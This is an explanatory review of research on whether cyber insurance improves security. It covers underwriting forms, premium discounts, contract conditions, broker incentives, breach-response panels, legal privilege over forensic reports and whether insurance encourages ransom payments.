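# Evidence that cyber insurance does little to improve policyholders' security

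## What cyber insurers were expected to do for security

Cyber insurance pays for an organisation's losses when someone breaks into its computers, steals its data, or locks its files and demands a ransom (ransomware). US insurers launched the first internet policies in the late 1990s. Almost from the start, security experts and later governments hoped that insurance would prevent attacks as well as pay for them. An insurer loses money when a customer gets hacked, so it has a motive to make its customers harder to hack. Insurers had done something similar when they helped develop fire codes for buildings.

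Researchers have mostly failed to find the same effect in cyber insurance. A fairly small group did much of this research. Daniel Woods, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, has interviewed insurers' staff and studied their paperwork, and has since worked with Coalition, a company that sells cyber insurance. Tyler Moore, at the University of Tulsa, studies the economics of computer security. Rainer Böhme, at the University of Innsbruck, has modelled how cyber insurance markets should behave. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, wrote the standard history of the business. Daniel Schwarcz, of the University of Minnesota Law School, is an insurance lawyer who is sceptical about what insurers can do for safety in general.

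### What a policy covers and how a buyer gets one

Most policies combine first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays for the buyer's own losses, such as income lost while systems are down, the cost of restoring data and notifying customers, and sometimes ransom payments. Third-party cover pays for claims others bring against the buyer, including legal defence and settlements. Most insurers refuse to cover stolen trade secrets.

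An organisation can buy cyber insurance as a stand-alone policy or as an addition to one it already holds. The stand-alone market grew largely because insurers excluded cyber losses from their property, crime and liability policies (American Academy of Actuaries, 2023). US courts also contributed to this growth by routinely rejecting cyber claims under general liability policies. Businesses learned from these rulings that they needed the new product, according to Talesh (2022) in *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy*, a review of Wolff's history.

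Most cyber insurers are large general insurers, and none dominates the market. According to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024), Chubb was the largest in the United States in 2022, with $605 million in premiums, under 9% of the market. An insurer that wants to impose strict security rules therefore competes with many others that may not want to.

An organisation that buys cyber insurance (the policyholder) usually goes through a broker, who finds cover and typically earns a percentage of the premium (the price of the policy). The applicant describes its business and security on an application form, which the broker takes to several insurers. At each insurer, an underwriter decides whether to cover the applicant, at what price and on what terms. The underwriter may question a large applicant's staff in a meeting or on a call. An offer sets the premium, a maximum payout,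 a deductible (the first part of any loss, which the policyholder bears) and any conditions. The broker negotiates the offers, and the buyer chooses one.

Very large buyers need more cover than one insurer will risk, so brokers stack several policies into a "tower". One insurer might take the first $10 million of losses above the deductible, and others take successive slices above that. Even then, a buyer may not get all the cover it wants. When hackers breached the retailer Target in 2013, it had pieced together $100 million of cover, and other insurers had turned it away when it asked for more.

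### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Insurance of any kind, not just cyber insurance, can lead to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. This can make policyholders' security worse. Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to seek insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones.

Suppose a serious attack would cost a firm $1 million, and the firm has a 6% chance of suffering one each year. Good backups and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password) would cut that chance to 2% and cost $30,000 a year. An uninsured firm should pay for them, because they lower its expected annual loss from $60,000 to $20,000. If the firm instead has full insurance, at a premium that stays the same with or without the safeguards, the insurer gets the $40,000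 saving while the firm still pays the $30,000. The firm then has a financial incentive to drop the safeguards, a problem known as moral hazard. A deductible only partly solves it. With a $250,000 deductible, the safeguards save the firm $10,000 a year, which is still less than they cost. The firm would break even on them only if the deductible reached $750,000, which would leave just a quarter of the loss insured.

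Adverse selection can arise when the insurer cannot tell which applicants have these safeguards. If half of them do, the insurer must charge everyone the average expected loss, $40,000, to cover its claims. Careful firms then pay twice their expected loss, so some of them don't buy insurance. The remaining buyers are riskier on average, and the premium rises towards $60,000.

An insurer that could check for the safeguards could solve both problems by charging careful firms $20,000 and careless ones $60,000. The $40,000 difference would more than pay for the safeguards, which is why people hoped cyber insurance would improve security. This requires the insurer to see what a firm has installed and to know that the safeguards cut the risk from 6% to 2%.

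### From Schneier's forecast to official policy

The security writer Bruce Schneier had the boldest hopes for insurers. In *Insurance and the Computer Industry* (Schneier, 2001), he predicted that they would end up running the computer security industry. Every business would carry insurance, and its premium would depend on which firewall it used. Replacing insecure Windows machines with a secure version of Linux might halve a company's premium. Vendors of shoddy software would lose sales, and nobody would buy useless security products.

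One insurer, J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, had already begun to charge clients 5% to 15% more if they ran Microsoft's Windows NT in their internet operations, Bryce (2001) reported that May. Several larger insurers said they would not follow. Wurzler drew on more than 400 security analyses that his firm had done over three years, according to the eWeek article *Insurer: Microsoft Is a Costly Choice*. A security specialist dismissed his reasoning, telling the magazine that Windows was easier to keep patched than its rivals.

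Academics took up the idea anyway. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, called insurance a powerful tool for aligning market incentives with better internet security. In a 2008 report for ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, Böhme, Moore and two colleagues added that if insurers gave bigger discounts for some safeguards than for others, the discounts would show everyone which safeguards worked. Two years later Böhme and Galina Schwartz reviewed the theoretical literature and found that nobody had rigorously analysed these optimistic expectations. They also knew of no quantitative empirical work on cyber insurance markets.

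Governments adopted the idea that cyber insurance could improve security. In 2011 the US Department of Commerce called it a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought together 60 insurers, risk managers, engineers, academics and officials to discuss what was holding the market back. The readout, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), lists three ways in which insurance might help: spreading preventative measures, encouraging best practice by basing premiums on how well a firm protects itself, and limiting losses after an attack. Moore presented the expected benefits at the workshop, and years later he and Woods examined whether they had materialised.

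The European Commission's 2006 security strategy favoured market incentives, partly to avoid regulation. *Incentives and barriers of the cyber insurance market in Europe* (ENISA, 2012) looked for ways to get the market going. ENISA's director, quoted in Softpedia's *ENISA Wants a Cyber Insurance Market for European Companies*, called for a "prevention-focused" market that would raise security by putting a true cost on incidents. In December 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still said on its web page *Cybersecurity Insurance* that a robust market could reduce the number of successful attacks.

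Both 2012 documents described obstacles to improving security through insurance. Participants in the American workshop complained that the industry had no agreed security standards for comparing companies. ENISA listed poor data on losses and little knowledge of which protective measures worked. So officials knew that insurers lacked the information the scheme depended on, but expected a larger market to supply it.

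### Regulation by insurance

The hope that cyber insurance would improve security draws on a broader theory, regulation by insurance, which holds that insurers can reduce harm by setting and enforcing safety rules for their customers. Its best-known statement is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. *Outsourcing Regulation* argues that insurance can encourage care, whereas economists had long emphasized moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer bears any covered loss, so it gains from every loss it can prevent. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win business from its rivals. Insurers also see thousands of accidents, so they may know better than customers or government inspectors which precautions are worth their cost.

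In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, the two authors list what insurers do with these advantages. Before a loss, they vary premiums, inspect sites, coach customers and pay for safety research. American car insurers, for instance, run an institute that crash-tests vehicles. After a loss, they manage repairs and lawsuits, and they can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. Their examples include discounts for Lojack, an anti-theft transmitter for cars. Lojack deters car theft in general, so it also protects owners who haven't bought it, and too few people buy it. An insurer that covers many cars captures some of this wider benefit, which helps explain why the discounts often reach 20%.

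Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz criticized this "regulation thesis" in 2022. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but argue that an insurer that persuades its customers to be as careful as they would have been without insurance has undone damage that the insurance caused. They call this damage control. In the example above, the uninsured firm bought the safeguards of its own accord. A perfectly priced premium would lead the insured firm to buy them too, so its security would be the same as it would have been without insurance.

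To do better than that, an insurer has to correct a mistake or gap in the firm's own incentives. The firm may wrongly believe that its risk is already 2%, and so see no point in spending $30,000 until an insurer offers $40,000 off its premium. Or hackers may use its machines to attack others, a harm the firm does not pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "net regulatory effect", meaning less harm than there would have been without insurance, even after counting any carelessness that insurance encourages (moral hazard). Trout considers it undisputed that insurers sometimes achieve this. People disagree about how often, and under what conditions. Sceptics point to insurers that underprice risk to gain market share, or encourage customers to meet formal requirements without improving their security.

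This sets a demanding standard for evidence on cyber insurance, because an insurer may ask about security, offer discounts and give advice, and still leave its customers no safer than they would have been without insurance.

### The market since 1997

Steven Haase, an insurance agent in Atlanta, had clients who were putting banking online and could find nobody to insure them. A friend at the insurer AIG happened to need a new product that year. In an interview with Insurance Journal, *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (2018), Haase recalls launching their Internet Security Liability policy at a convention in Honolulu in April 1997, with a party for about 20 people. (Moore told the 2012 workshop that one insurer had sold cover for computer risks since the late 1970s, so "first" depends on what one counts.)

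Early insurers guessed at prices. AIG's Ty Sagalow later explained that the company had treated an attack that knocked a website offline as if it were a fire, asked some technology executives how long one might last and how often it might happen, and made an assumption. But the early insurers did examine their customers' security closely, and for a few years the market looked a little like Schneier's forecast. Woods and Wolff, drawing partly on Wolff's book, report that AIG took 25% off the premium for customers with an audited and certified security system. The broker InsureTrust had auditors test clients' networks and tell them how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses.

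Cyber insurance moved away from that model as it grew. By 2007 more than half of US states had laws that made companies notify people whose data they had lost, and cyber insurance became mainly a product for large firms that feared data breaches and the resulting lawsuits. Many new insurers entered the market. Insurance became plentiful and cheap, a condition known as a soft market, and questionnaires replaced most of the audits. Insurers did well. In 2018 they paid out about 35 cents in claims for each dollar of cyber premiums, compared with 62 cents across property and casualty insurance.

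Ransomware ended cyber insurers' easy profits. Among the largest US cyber insurers, claims rose from roughly a quarter of premiums in 2018 to roughly three quarters in 2021. Prices jumped and cover became scarce, a combination known as a hard market. Many organisations still had no policy, and US insurance regulators put the take-up rate at 33% in 2020.

Wolff (2022), in *Cyberinsurance Policy*, covers this history up to the ransomware years and concludes that cyber insurance has not improved cybersecurity or reduced cyber risks. She thinks it may have done some harm by making ransom payments normal. In *A kaleidoscope of risk*, an excerpt published in the magazine README, she finds that insurers have come close to meeting only one of the goals the Department of Homeland Security set in 2012, limiting losses after a breach. Even there, she doubts that fewer lawsuits make anyone more secure.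 She explains the poor results partly by the fact that "cyber" is not a single risk like fire. It spans crime, liability and property damage, and it changes faster than insurers can collect data on it.

Wolff worked from court records, government reports, insurance policies and interviews. These are good evidence of what insurers did and why, but weaker evidence of how secure policyholders would have been without insurance, which is the comparison Abraham and Schwarcz's objection requires.

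### Five mechanisms to test

"Insurers improve security" is too vague a claim to check directly. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, broke it into five mechanisms, which they collected from Schneier, the 2008 report and later writers:

1. Insurers assess an applicant's security and compare it with prevailing standards.
2. They reward good security through the premium, so that firms invest in it.
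3. They write security requirements into the contract, which the policyholder must meet for the cover to be valid.
4. They give policyholders quick access to specialist help after a breach.
5. They generate knowledge, by pooling claims data and paying for research into what prevents losses.

Woods and Moore then compared each claim with interviews and earlier studies, and found that insurers had clearly succeeded only in helping after a breach. The mechanisms depend on one another. An insurer cannot reward safeguards it has not assessed, and without the knowledge from the fifth mechanism, it has little basis for choosing which ones to reward. The next sections cover the five mechanisms in order, beginning with what an underwriter learns about an applicant.

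## Assessing applicants, setting premiums and writing conditions

### What underwriters ask

Woods and Moore based their conclusion on interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where specialist insurers sell to clients worldwide, and on earlier studies of forms, price formulas and claims. Woods's doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (2019), gives more detail on the interviews. A broking firm arranged introductions to 11 insurers, some selling standard policies to small businesses and others covering multinationals. All 11 provided their application forms, nine completed a questionnaire, and nine gave an hour-long interview.

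Of the nine, eight regularly used application forms, and seven phoned the applicant's IT team. Only three used automated risk tools, and one carried out on-site audits. Underwriters therefore got most of their information about an applicant's security from the applicant.

The 11 forms contained 1,043 questions, about three quarters of them closed, such as yes-or-no questions. Woods sorted them by the sections of ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that lists security controls (specific safeguards such as backups or patching), and asked the underwriters how much each section mattered. Underwriters rated access control and encryption as important, but the forms had relatively few questions on them and more questions on high-level policies than the ratings would justify. Only six forms included a direct question about whether the applicant had a backup system. The mismatch may have innocent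 explanations, since some topics need fewer questions and underwriters also learn things on calls. With nine respondents, it is suggestive at best.

Larger collections of forms have similar gaps, though. In 2017 Woods and three colleagues compared 24 application forms with two popular security standards, and many of the forms had no questions on entire sections of those standards. US insurers that hold a state licence must file their policies, forms and price formulas with the state's regulator. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues downloaded 235 of these filings, made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Only some contained an application form. After removing duplicates, they had 34 forms, with a median of 26 questions.

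Those insurers mainly asked what sensitive data an applicant held, how much of it, and whether the applicant complied with privacy laws and payment-card rules. Few asked about the applicant's computers and networks, and only one asked about the security budget. Insurers that asked about a security policy usually checked that it existed, not what was in it. Romanosky and colleagues saw no substantial change in the documents over the decade.

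Counting records made sense when insurers mostly paid for data breaches, because the cost of notifying people rises with the number of people. One of the Lloyd's underwriters called the record count the most important piece of information. It helps predict how much a breach will cost, but is little help in predicting how likely one is. It is also a poor guide to ransomware, which can shut down a factory that holds hardly any personal data.

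Insurers would not necessarily get better answers by asking better questions. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending on IT security, which many respondents cannot separate from the general IT budget. Some of the Lloyd's underwriters told Woods and Moore that applicants left questions unanswered. One said a firm could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

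### How a premium is built

Romanosky and colleagues found 69 distinct pricing schemes in their filings. Nineteen used a flat rate, which a few varied by a basic hazard grouping. The other 50 adjusted a base rate for factors such as industry and claims history, and 39 of these also took account of security. The remaining 30 schemes, or 43% of the total, ignored security (Woods and Moore put the figure at 45%). The sample excludes insurers that sell without a state licence, which don't have to file prices and may account for a sizeable share of the market.

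In one example from the slides that Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues prepared on the same research, the insurer charged every small business a flat rate of $153, whatever its security. It put the chance of a computer attack at 0.2% and the average loss at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60, and then added a margin for profit.

For the more elaborate kind, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2019), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, reproduce part of a real rate filing, the document in which a US insurer shows a state regulator how it calculates premiums. They use it to price a policy for a retailer with $50 million in revenue:

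| What the insurer looks at | The retailer | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50–100 million band | starts at $5,225 |
| Deductible | $25,000 | × 0.95 |
| Maximum payout | $1 million | × 1 |
| Industry | hazard class 2 | × 1 |
| **Premium** | | **$4,964** |

The premium depends heavily on revenue and industry. A firm with revenue under $10 million would pay $1,818 for the same cover. If the retailer belonged to hazard class 4, a riskier group of industries, its multiplier would be 1.905 and its premium $9,456.

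This part of the filing has no multiplier for security, but other insurers' filings show what one might look like. Underwriters can often multiply the price by anything from 0.75 to 1.25, at their discretion, to reflect a policyholder's characteristics. Woods describes an unusually explicit scheme in which the insurer asks ten security questions, each worth about 5% of the price. An applicant has to answer all ten satisfactorily to get the full 25% discount, which would save $1,241 on the retailer's premium. A single good answer would be worth about $250.

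Another insurer, in the slides by Romanosky and colleagues, took 10% to 20% off the premium for applicants who had a written security policy and reviewed it every year. A firm could earn that discount mostly by producing a document. Insurers may multiply several such factors, so the total discount can exceed 25%.

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained their prices to the regulator, and many admitted that they had little data. Some copied competitors, which insurance professionals told the researchers was normal practice. One insurer used ten years of trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people accused of mismanaging things like pension plans. Another had received no cyber claims in three years, so it could not tell from its own claims whether good backups should earn a discount of 5% or 50%.

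### Whether a discount pays for a control

The invented firm in the previous section would install safeguards costing $30,000 a year because its insurer took $40,000 off the premium. The retailer's entire premium is less than $5,000, so if its safeguards also cost $30,000, even waiving the whole premium would not cover them.

Pain and Romanosky (2026) make the same point in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body. They doubt that a firm would change its decisions to save $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000, especially if the security investment costs $100,000.

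Insurers may have good reason to offer only small discounts. A premium is small when the insurer expects to pay out little, and a discount can't exceed what the insurer expects to save on claims. Woods and colleagues inferred from the prices in 26 rate filings that a retailer of this size had about a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. A control that halved this risk would justify only a small discount. The control would mainly benefit the retailer, which bears the losses that the policy doesn't cover.

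The Lloyd's underwriters formed an overall view of an applicant rather than pricing each control, and they could not put a number on the effect of any one safeguard. One told Woods and Moore that keeping good logs would not earn anything like 10% off. In Sweden, where Ulrik Franke interviewed 15 insurance professionals, some insurers offered discounts in principle but did not give them in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) that a traditional policy allows a lower premium only at purchase or renewal, so a firm that installs a control in between has to wait until renewal for a lower premium.

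Even a generous discount might go to firms that would have had the control anyway. Woods and Moore compare this to student discounts at cinemas, since nobody enrols at a university to save money on films. They argue that a sensible firm will already have bought any control worth its cost, because the firm gains more from it than the insurer does. Such a discount can still limit adverse selection by keeping careful firms in the market, but it doesn't make them more secure.

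A reasonable objection to this argument is that one firm's security can protect others, much as Lojack trackers in some cars help protect cars without them. In theory, an insurer that covers many firms should therefore pay for more security than each would choose alone. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this, and Woods and Moore regard it as mostly an academic idea. A discount might also persuade a firm that underestimates its own risk to invest in security.

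An underwriter can also refuse cover. Some of Woods's interviewees said that technical controls might not change the price but could decide whether they made an offer. The possibility of being refused is potentially a much stronger incentive than a 5% discount, provided the applicant can't just get a policy from another insurer.

### Why contracts rarely required basic security

An insurer could also make security a condition of the contract, for example by refusing to pay if the policyholder had stopped installing security patches. Policymakers expected such terms, which would be useful because an application form describes a firm's security only on the day someone fills it in. Woods and Moore found these terms "mysteriously absent". Insurers were much more likely to exclude types of loss, or causes such as war.

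Some cyber insurance policies did contain clauses about careless security. The slides by Romanosky and colleagues list "disregard for computer security" among the common exclusions, although the most common exclusions in their published article concern matters like fraud and deliberate lawbreaking. The existence of such clauses doesn't show that insurers could enforce them.

The main example is *Columbia Casualty Company v. Cottage Health System*, in which the insurer refused to cover a hospital operator after an incident. Columbia Casualty said that Cottage had left systems on their factory default settings and used software that no longer received security patches, despite saying otherwise on its insurance application. If that was true, Cottage had neglected some of the most basic precautions, and the insurer had priced the policy on false information.

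Woods and Moore describe this as the first case of its kind. Many people in the industry thought that Cottage's side should have negotiated the terms out of the contract. They expected a buyer's advisers to remove the kind of clause that policymakers were hoping for. One dispute cannot show how often insurers used such clauses, but it helps explain why an insurer might hesitate to insist on them.

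Insurers also had commercial reasons to hesitate. They sell a promise to pay, and customers will not buy it if they expect an argument over every missed patch. Large organisations rarely implement any control perfectly, so a strict clause could void cover for firms that had made a decent effort. Woods and Moore recall the Lloyd's underwriter Cuthbert Heath, who became famous for offering to pay all claims in full after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. A reputation for paying claims attracts customers, including some who neglect their security.

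### Brokers and the soft market

Brokers also have reasons to resist security conditions. Suppose the retailer above could get 25% off by accepting a list of obligations, and its broker earns a 10% commission. The broker would lose about $124 in commission and spend time explaining the obligations. The client might well blame the broker if it later broke an obligation and lost its cover. Woods and Moore suggest that commission leads brokers to negotiate for broad cover with few obligations, even where a stricter policy would be cheaper.

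Brokers steer applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding application process, so insurers that ask harder questions lose business. Woods and Moore call this a race to the bottom. One underwriter told Woods that brokers take "the path of least resistance". Another had seen more and more applicants offer a financial statement and an hour's phone call instead of a completed form.

Very large buyers, who need towers of policies, may complete only the lead insurer's form, or none at all, and present their security to all the underwriters on a single call. As a result, records for the largest risks can be the hardest to compare.

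A soft market makes all this worse. One underwriter said that people then avoid asking questions "because they're desperate to get the revenue in". Several interviewees wanted cover to become scarcer so that they could be more demanding. Underwriters have some motive to blame brokers and rivals for their own thin assessments, but prices at the time fit their accounts. Woods and colleagues found that one insurer had cut its rate by more than 40% after nine years.

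Payment-card companies jointly wrote a security standard for merchants, and a merchant that rejects it can't take cards. Insurers that jointly set minimum standards for policyholders would probably break competition law, and they have nothing as powerful to withhold. The card standard also has a mixed record. After nearly every large theft of card data, investigators have found that the merchant was breaking the rules, and Woods and Moore think these findings have made firms less willing to spend money on complying.

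Careful firms could in principle break the cycle by seeking out strict insurers, which should have fewer claims and be able to charge less. They would need brokers to identify these insurers, and brokers earn no extra commission for doing so. Insurers did demand more controls when ransomware made cover scarce. But US prices softened again in 2025, according to Fitch Ratings in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), so insurers may again be under pressure to relax their security requirements.

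### A test on a large broker's data

Most of this evidence predates the ransomware wave, and much of it comes from documents and interviews. Dingchen Ning, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, has since tested similar questions statistically. His 2025 study, which he summarises in the report by Pain and Romanosky, uses records from one of the largest insurance brokers, covering US firms' insurance and cyber incidents from 2019 to 2022. The data also include scores from external scans, which are automated checks of an organisation's internet-facing systems.

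Firms with past incidents or poor scores were more likely to have insurance. This could mean that risky firms seek cover, or that insurers knowingly accept them at higher prices. To distinguish between these explanations, Ning used surveys in which firms rated their own security and said whether they intended to apply. The survey data were complete enough only for 2021 and 2022.

Firms became more likely to want insurance after an incident or a fall in their security score. Their own survey answers were a statistically significant predictor of which firms then got it, but their size and security score were not. Insurers therefore did screen applicants, but largely on what applicants told them, even though earlier research had found that external scores help predict incidents.

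Security scores also made no meaningful difference to premiums. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping how much cover they sold, particularly to large firms. A cap protects the insurer but doesn't reward a firm for improving its score, and it may not reflect a judgement about the firm's security. In *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024) argue that the possibility of extreme losses, and uncertainty about how likely they are, limit how much cover insurers can supply to anyone.

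Ning gives some reasons for caution. Often only large insurers have access to the scores. It takes time to establish whether a score is reliable, and vendors sometimes revise scores after an incident, which makes them look more predictive than they were when an underwriter had to decide. Insurers may therefore have had good reason to ignore them. The data also come from a single broker, and a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the scores had no effect. But 2021 and 2022 included some of the hardest market conditions cyber insurers had seen, which is when they would be most expected to be selective.

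Encouragingly, Ning found no evidence of moral hazard. After firms bought insurance, their security scores did not worsen and they did not become more likely to suffer an incident. Theory had mostly predicted otherwise. In the model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, for example, buying insurance usually leads a firm to do less prevention. Insured firms may have kept up their security because caps, deductibles and uninsured losses left them with plenty to lose, but they would already have had that reason to take care before they bought a policy.

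## Responding to breaches and learning from them

Woods and Moore credited cyber insurers with one clear success, giving policyholders quick access to specialist help after a breach. Later research broadly supports this view, but it also suggests that the way this help is arranged keeps insurers from learning which security controls failed.

Much of the evidence comes from a single series of interviews, which led to three papers. For *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, Woods and Böhme (2021) interviewed 29 people, mostly technical investigators and insurance staff. They also collected 24 insurers' published lists of approved response firms, which had 480 entries covering 151 firms. They used this material to draw up 12 general statements about how the market works, then presented them on a live video stream and invited practitioners to contradict them. Sixty-one people watched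 and 17 commented. The comments led Woods and Böhme to drop one statement, that victims often replace their investigators partway through.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) added 40 interviews, 23 of them with breach lawyers, the outside lawyers who direct the response to a security incident. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) used the same 69 interviews to examine the legal side, so the papers do not independently confirm one another. The interviews cover the US market well, with people from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the technical firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists.

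### From the hotline to the claim

A policyholder that discovers an attack calls its insurer's hotline. In the United States a law firm usually answers, and one investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that many of these calls never reach the insurer. A breach lawyer then coordinates the investigation, the notices to customers and any public statements.

The lawyer recommends a forensic firm, usually from the insurer's approved list, or panel, to work out how the attackers got in and what they took. Panel firms agree their prices in advance, typically about 30% below market rates. When buying the policy, a policyholder can ask the insurer to add another firm to the panel. If the policyholder hires a firm that hasn't been added, the insurer may refuse to pay the bill.

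The forensic firm updates the lawyer as it works, often in daily calls. It usually doesn't write a final report. The insurer mostly hears about the incident by phone from the lawyer, and pays for the response along with the policyholder's other covered losses.

This system has advantages, especially for small firms that have no plan for an attack. A victim that had to find its own investigators would be bargaining while the attackers were still doing damage, whereas the insurer has already bargained on behalf of all its policyholders. The insurer can also stop sending work to investigators who perform badly, which is a stronger threat than a single victim could make. Woods and Böhme compare the system to the fire brigades that insurers funded before cities did.

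The quality of the investigations is less certain. In an example from Woods and Böhme, a thorough investigation costs $500 an hour and a shallow one $250. If the insurer can't tell them apart, a forensic firm can charge for the first and deliver the second, so the insurer has no reason to pay more than $250. Insurers rely on lawyers to judge the work, and the lawyers in the study stressed qualities such as responsiveness and willingness to take cases. A cheap investigation may be good enough for a routine email break-in. The interviewers did not measure whether insured victims recovered faster than uninsured ones, so the evidence for this success consists of practitioners' accounts and economic reasoning.

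A breach can also lead a victim to improve its security. Forensic firms often install monitoring software while they investigate, and three interviewees said that more than half of victims paid to keep it. Insurers neither require nor pay for this, and some victims would probably have bought similar software after a breach anyway.

### Why lawyers discourage written reports

Insurers put lawyers in charge when they mainly covered data breaches, for which lawsuits were among the largest costs. They kept the arrangement when ransomware took over, although most ransomware losses come from disruption. (Some people fear that AI insurers will also work to limit liability rather than risk.)

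In a US lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. If an investigator writes that a hospital had ignored security patches for a year, patients who sue the hospital will want that report. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose is legal advice. It can also cover communications with experts the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A forensic report is therefore more likely to stay secret if a lawyer commissions it.

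Hiring a forensic firm through lawyers doesn't always keep its report confidential. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the breach, and together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report explained which defences had failed and how to fix them. When customers sued, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report. The bank had failed to show that, without the threat of a lawsuit, it would have commissioned a very different report or none at all. It had also shared the report with technical and management staff, and already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach.

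In response to the 2020 ruling, lawyers tried harder to make investigations look like legal work, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. For example, they hired forensic firms that had never worked for the client and let fewer employees see the findings. They also put less in writing, since nobody can demand a report that doesn't exist. One lawyer had commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling, and went without them in at least 75% afterwards. About half of the 23 lawyers routinely told forensic firms not to write a final report. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to do this.

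Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Recommendations worry lawyers most. If a client makes only three of nine recommended improvements, and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

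All this makes it harder for victims to fix their security. Their IT staff may hear the recommendations only in a call, or second-hand from a lawyer who doesn't fully understand them. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block. A written report also helps an IT department argue for a bigger budget, and it remains available after the people who took the call have left. Several lawyers said they were least likely to ask for a report when the client's security had been very poor, even though those clients have the most to learn from one.

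### What insurers fail to learn

Insurers need the same information to set prices. Suppose a policyholder says on its application that it uses multi-factor authentication, but attackers still get in with a stolen password. The attackers may have bypassed the second check, or the firm may have left it off for one old account. In the first case, the insurer might reduce its discount for multi-factor authentication. In the second, it should ask applicants whether every account has it. An insurer that knows only that ransomware locked the firm's files can't tell which change to make. It can still compare how often policyholders with and without a control make claims, but that comparison relies on answers to its crude questionnaires.

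One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims, according to *Lessons Lost*. An employee at one insurer said the calls it gets instead of reports are like a game of telephone, with facts changing as they pass from the forensic firm to the client to the lawyer. One underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company overhauled its approach based on the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

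Privilege is only part of the explanation. US courts generally let policyholders share privileged documents with their liability insurers, because both want to defeat the lawsuit. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided whether this applied to cyber insurers, and the lawyers did not want their clients to be the test case. Most insurers accepted the lawyers' caution, because they would have to pay for any lawsuit resulting from the breach, and some feared that demanding reports would drive customers away.

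Underwriters wanted the reports more than claims staff did, but one insurer's employee said that most insurers couldn't interpret them. In the slides for his talk on *Lessons Lost*, Böhme wrote that insurers had not caused the problem and were dealing with it cleverly. That is fair as a description of their short-term interests, since secrecy keeps down the cost of the current claim. But secrecy also makes it harder for the insurer to price the next policy.

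By 2022, a few insurers had begun to seek more information about breaches. One refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another drafted a policy requiring customers to share all such reports. A third held review meetings after paying claims, when policyholders no longer had to fear rejection, but the policyholders often still said little. These are isolated anecdotes, and practice may have changed since.

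### The lawyers' defence

The lawyers had reasonable arguments for caution. First impressions of a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's hacked computer, until timestamps showed that the attack had started earlier. Investigators can overreach, as when a preliminary report accused a client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". Some recommendations are boilerplate, or advertisements for the forensic firm's other services. Most lawyers thought that clients were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, although a sizeable minority disagreed. A candid report may help other companies, but a lawyer's duty is to the client, who could lose a lawsuit because of it.

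Schwarcz and colleagues reply that lawyers exaggerate the danger. Few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, and fewer still reach discovery. The incidents that insurers send to specialist breach lawyers tend to be small, which makes costly litigation even less likely. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on privilege also protects these lawyers' business. Four law firms held 38% of the places for lawyers on insurers' lists, and one of them, Mullen Coughlin, appeared on 20 of the 24 lists in 2022.

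The forensic firms that criticize the lawyers have a financial interest too, since they sell both reports and the work that reports recommend. Comparing later breaches at victims that did and did not get a written report would give better evidence, but the interviews could not provide that comparison.

### Whether insurance encourages ransom payments

Wolff makes a more serious charge, that insurance has made it normal to pay ransoms. Woods and Böhme set out the economic argument that critics use. If criminals demand $100,000 and rebuilding the victim's systems would cost $400,000, paying is cheaper for the victim and its insurer. But it harms future victims, because it finances further attacks and shows other criminals that ransomware is profitable. Uninsured victims would also be tempted to pay, but victims are more likely to pay if an insurer reimburses some or all of the ransom. However,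 cover for lost income and data restoration makes it easier to refuse.

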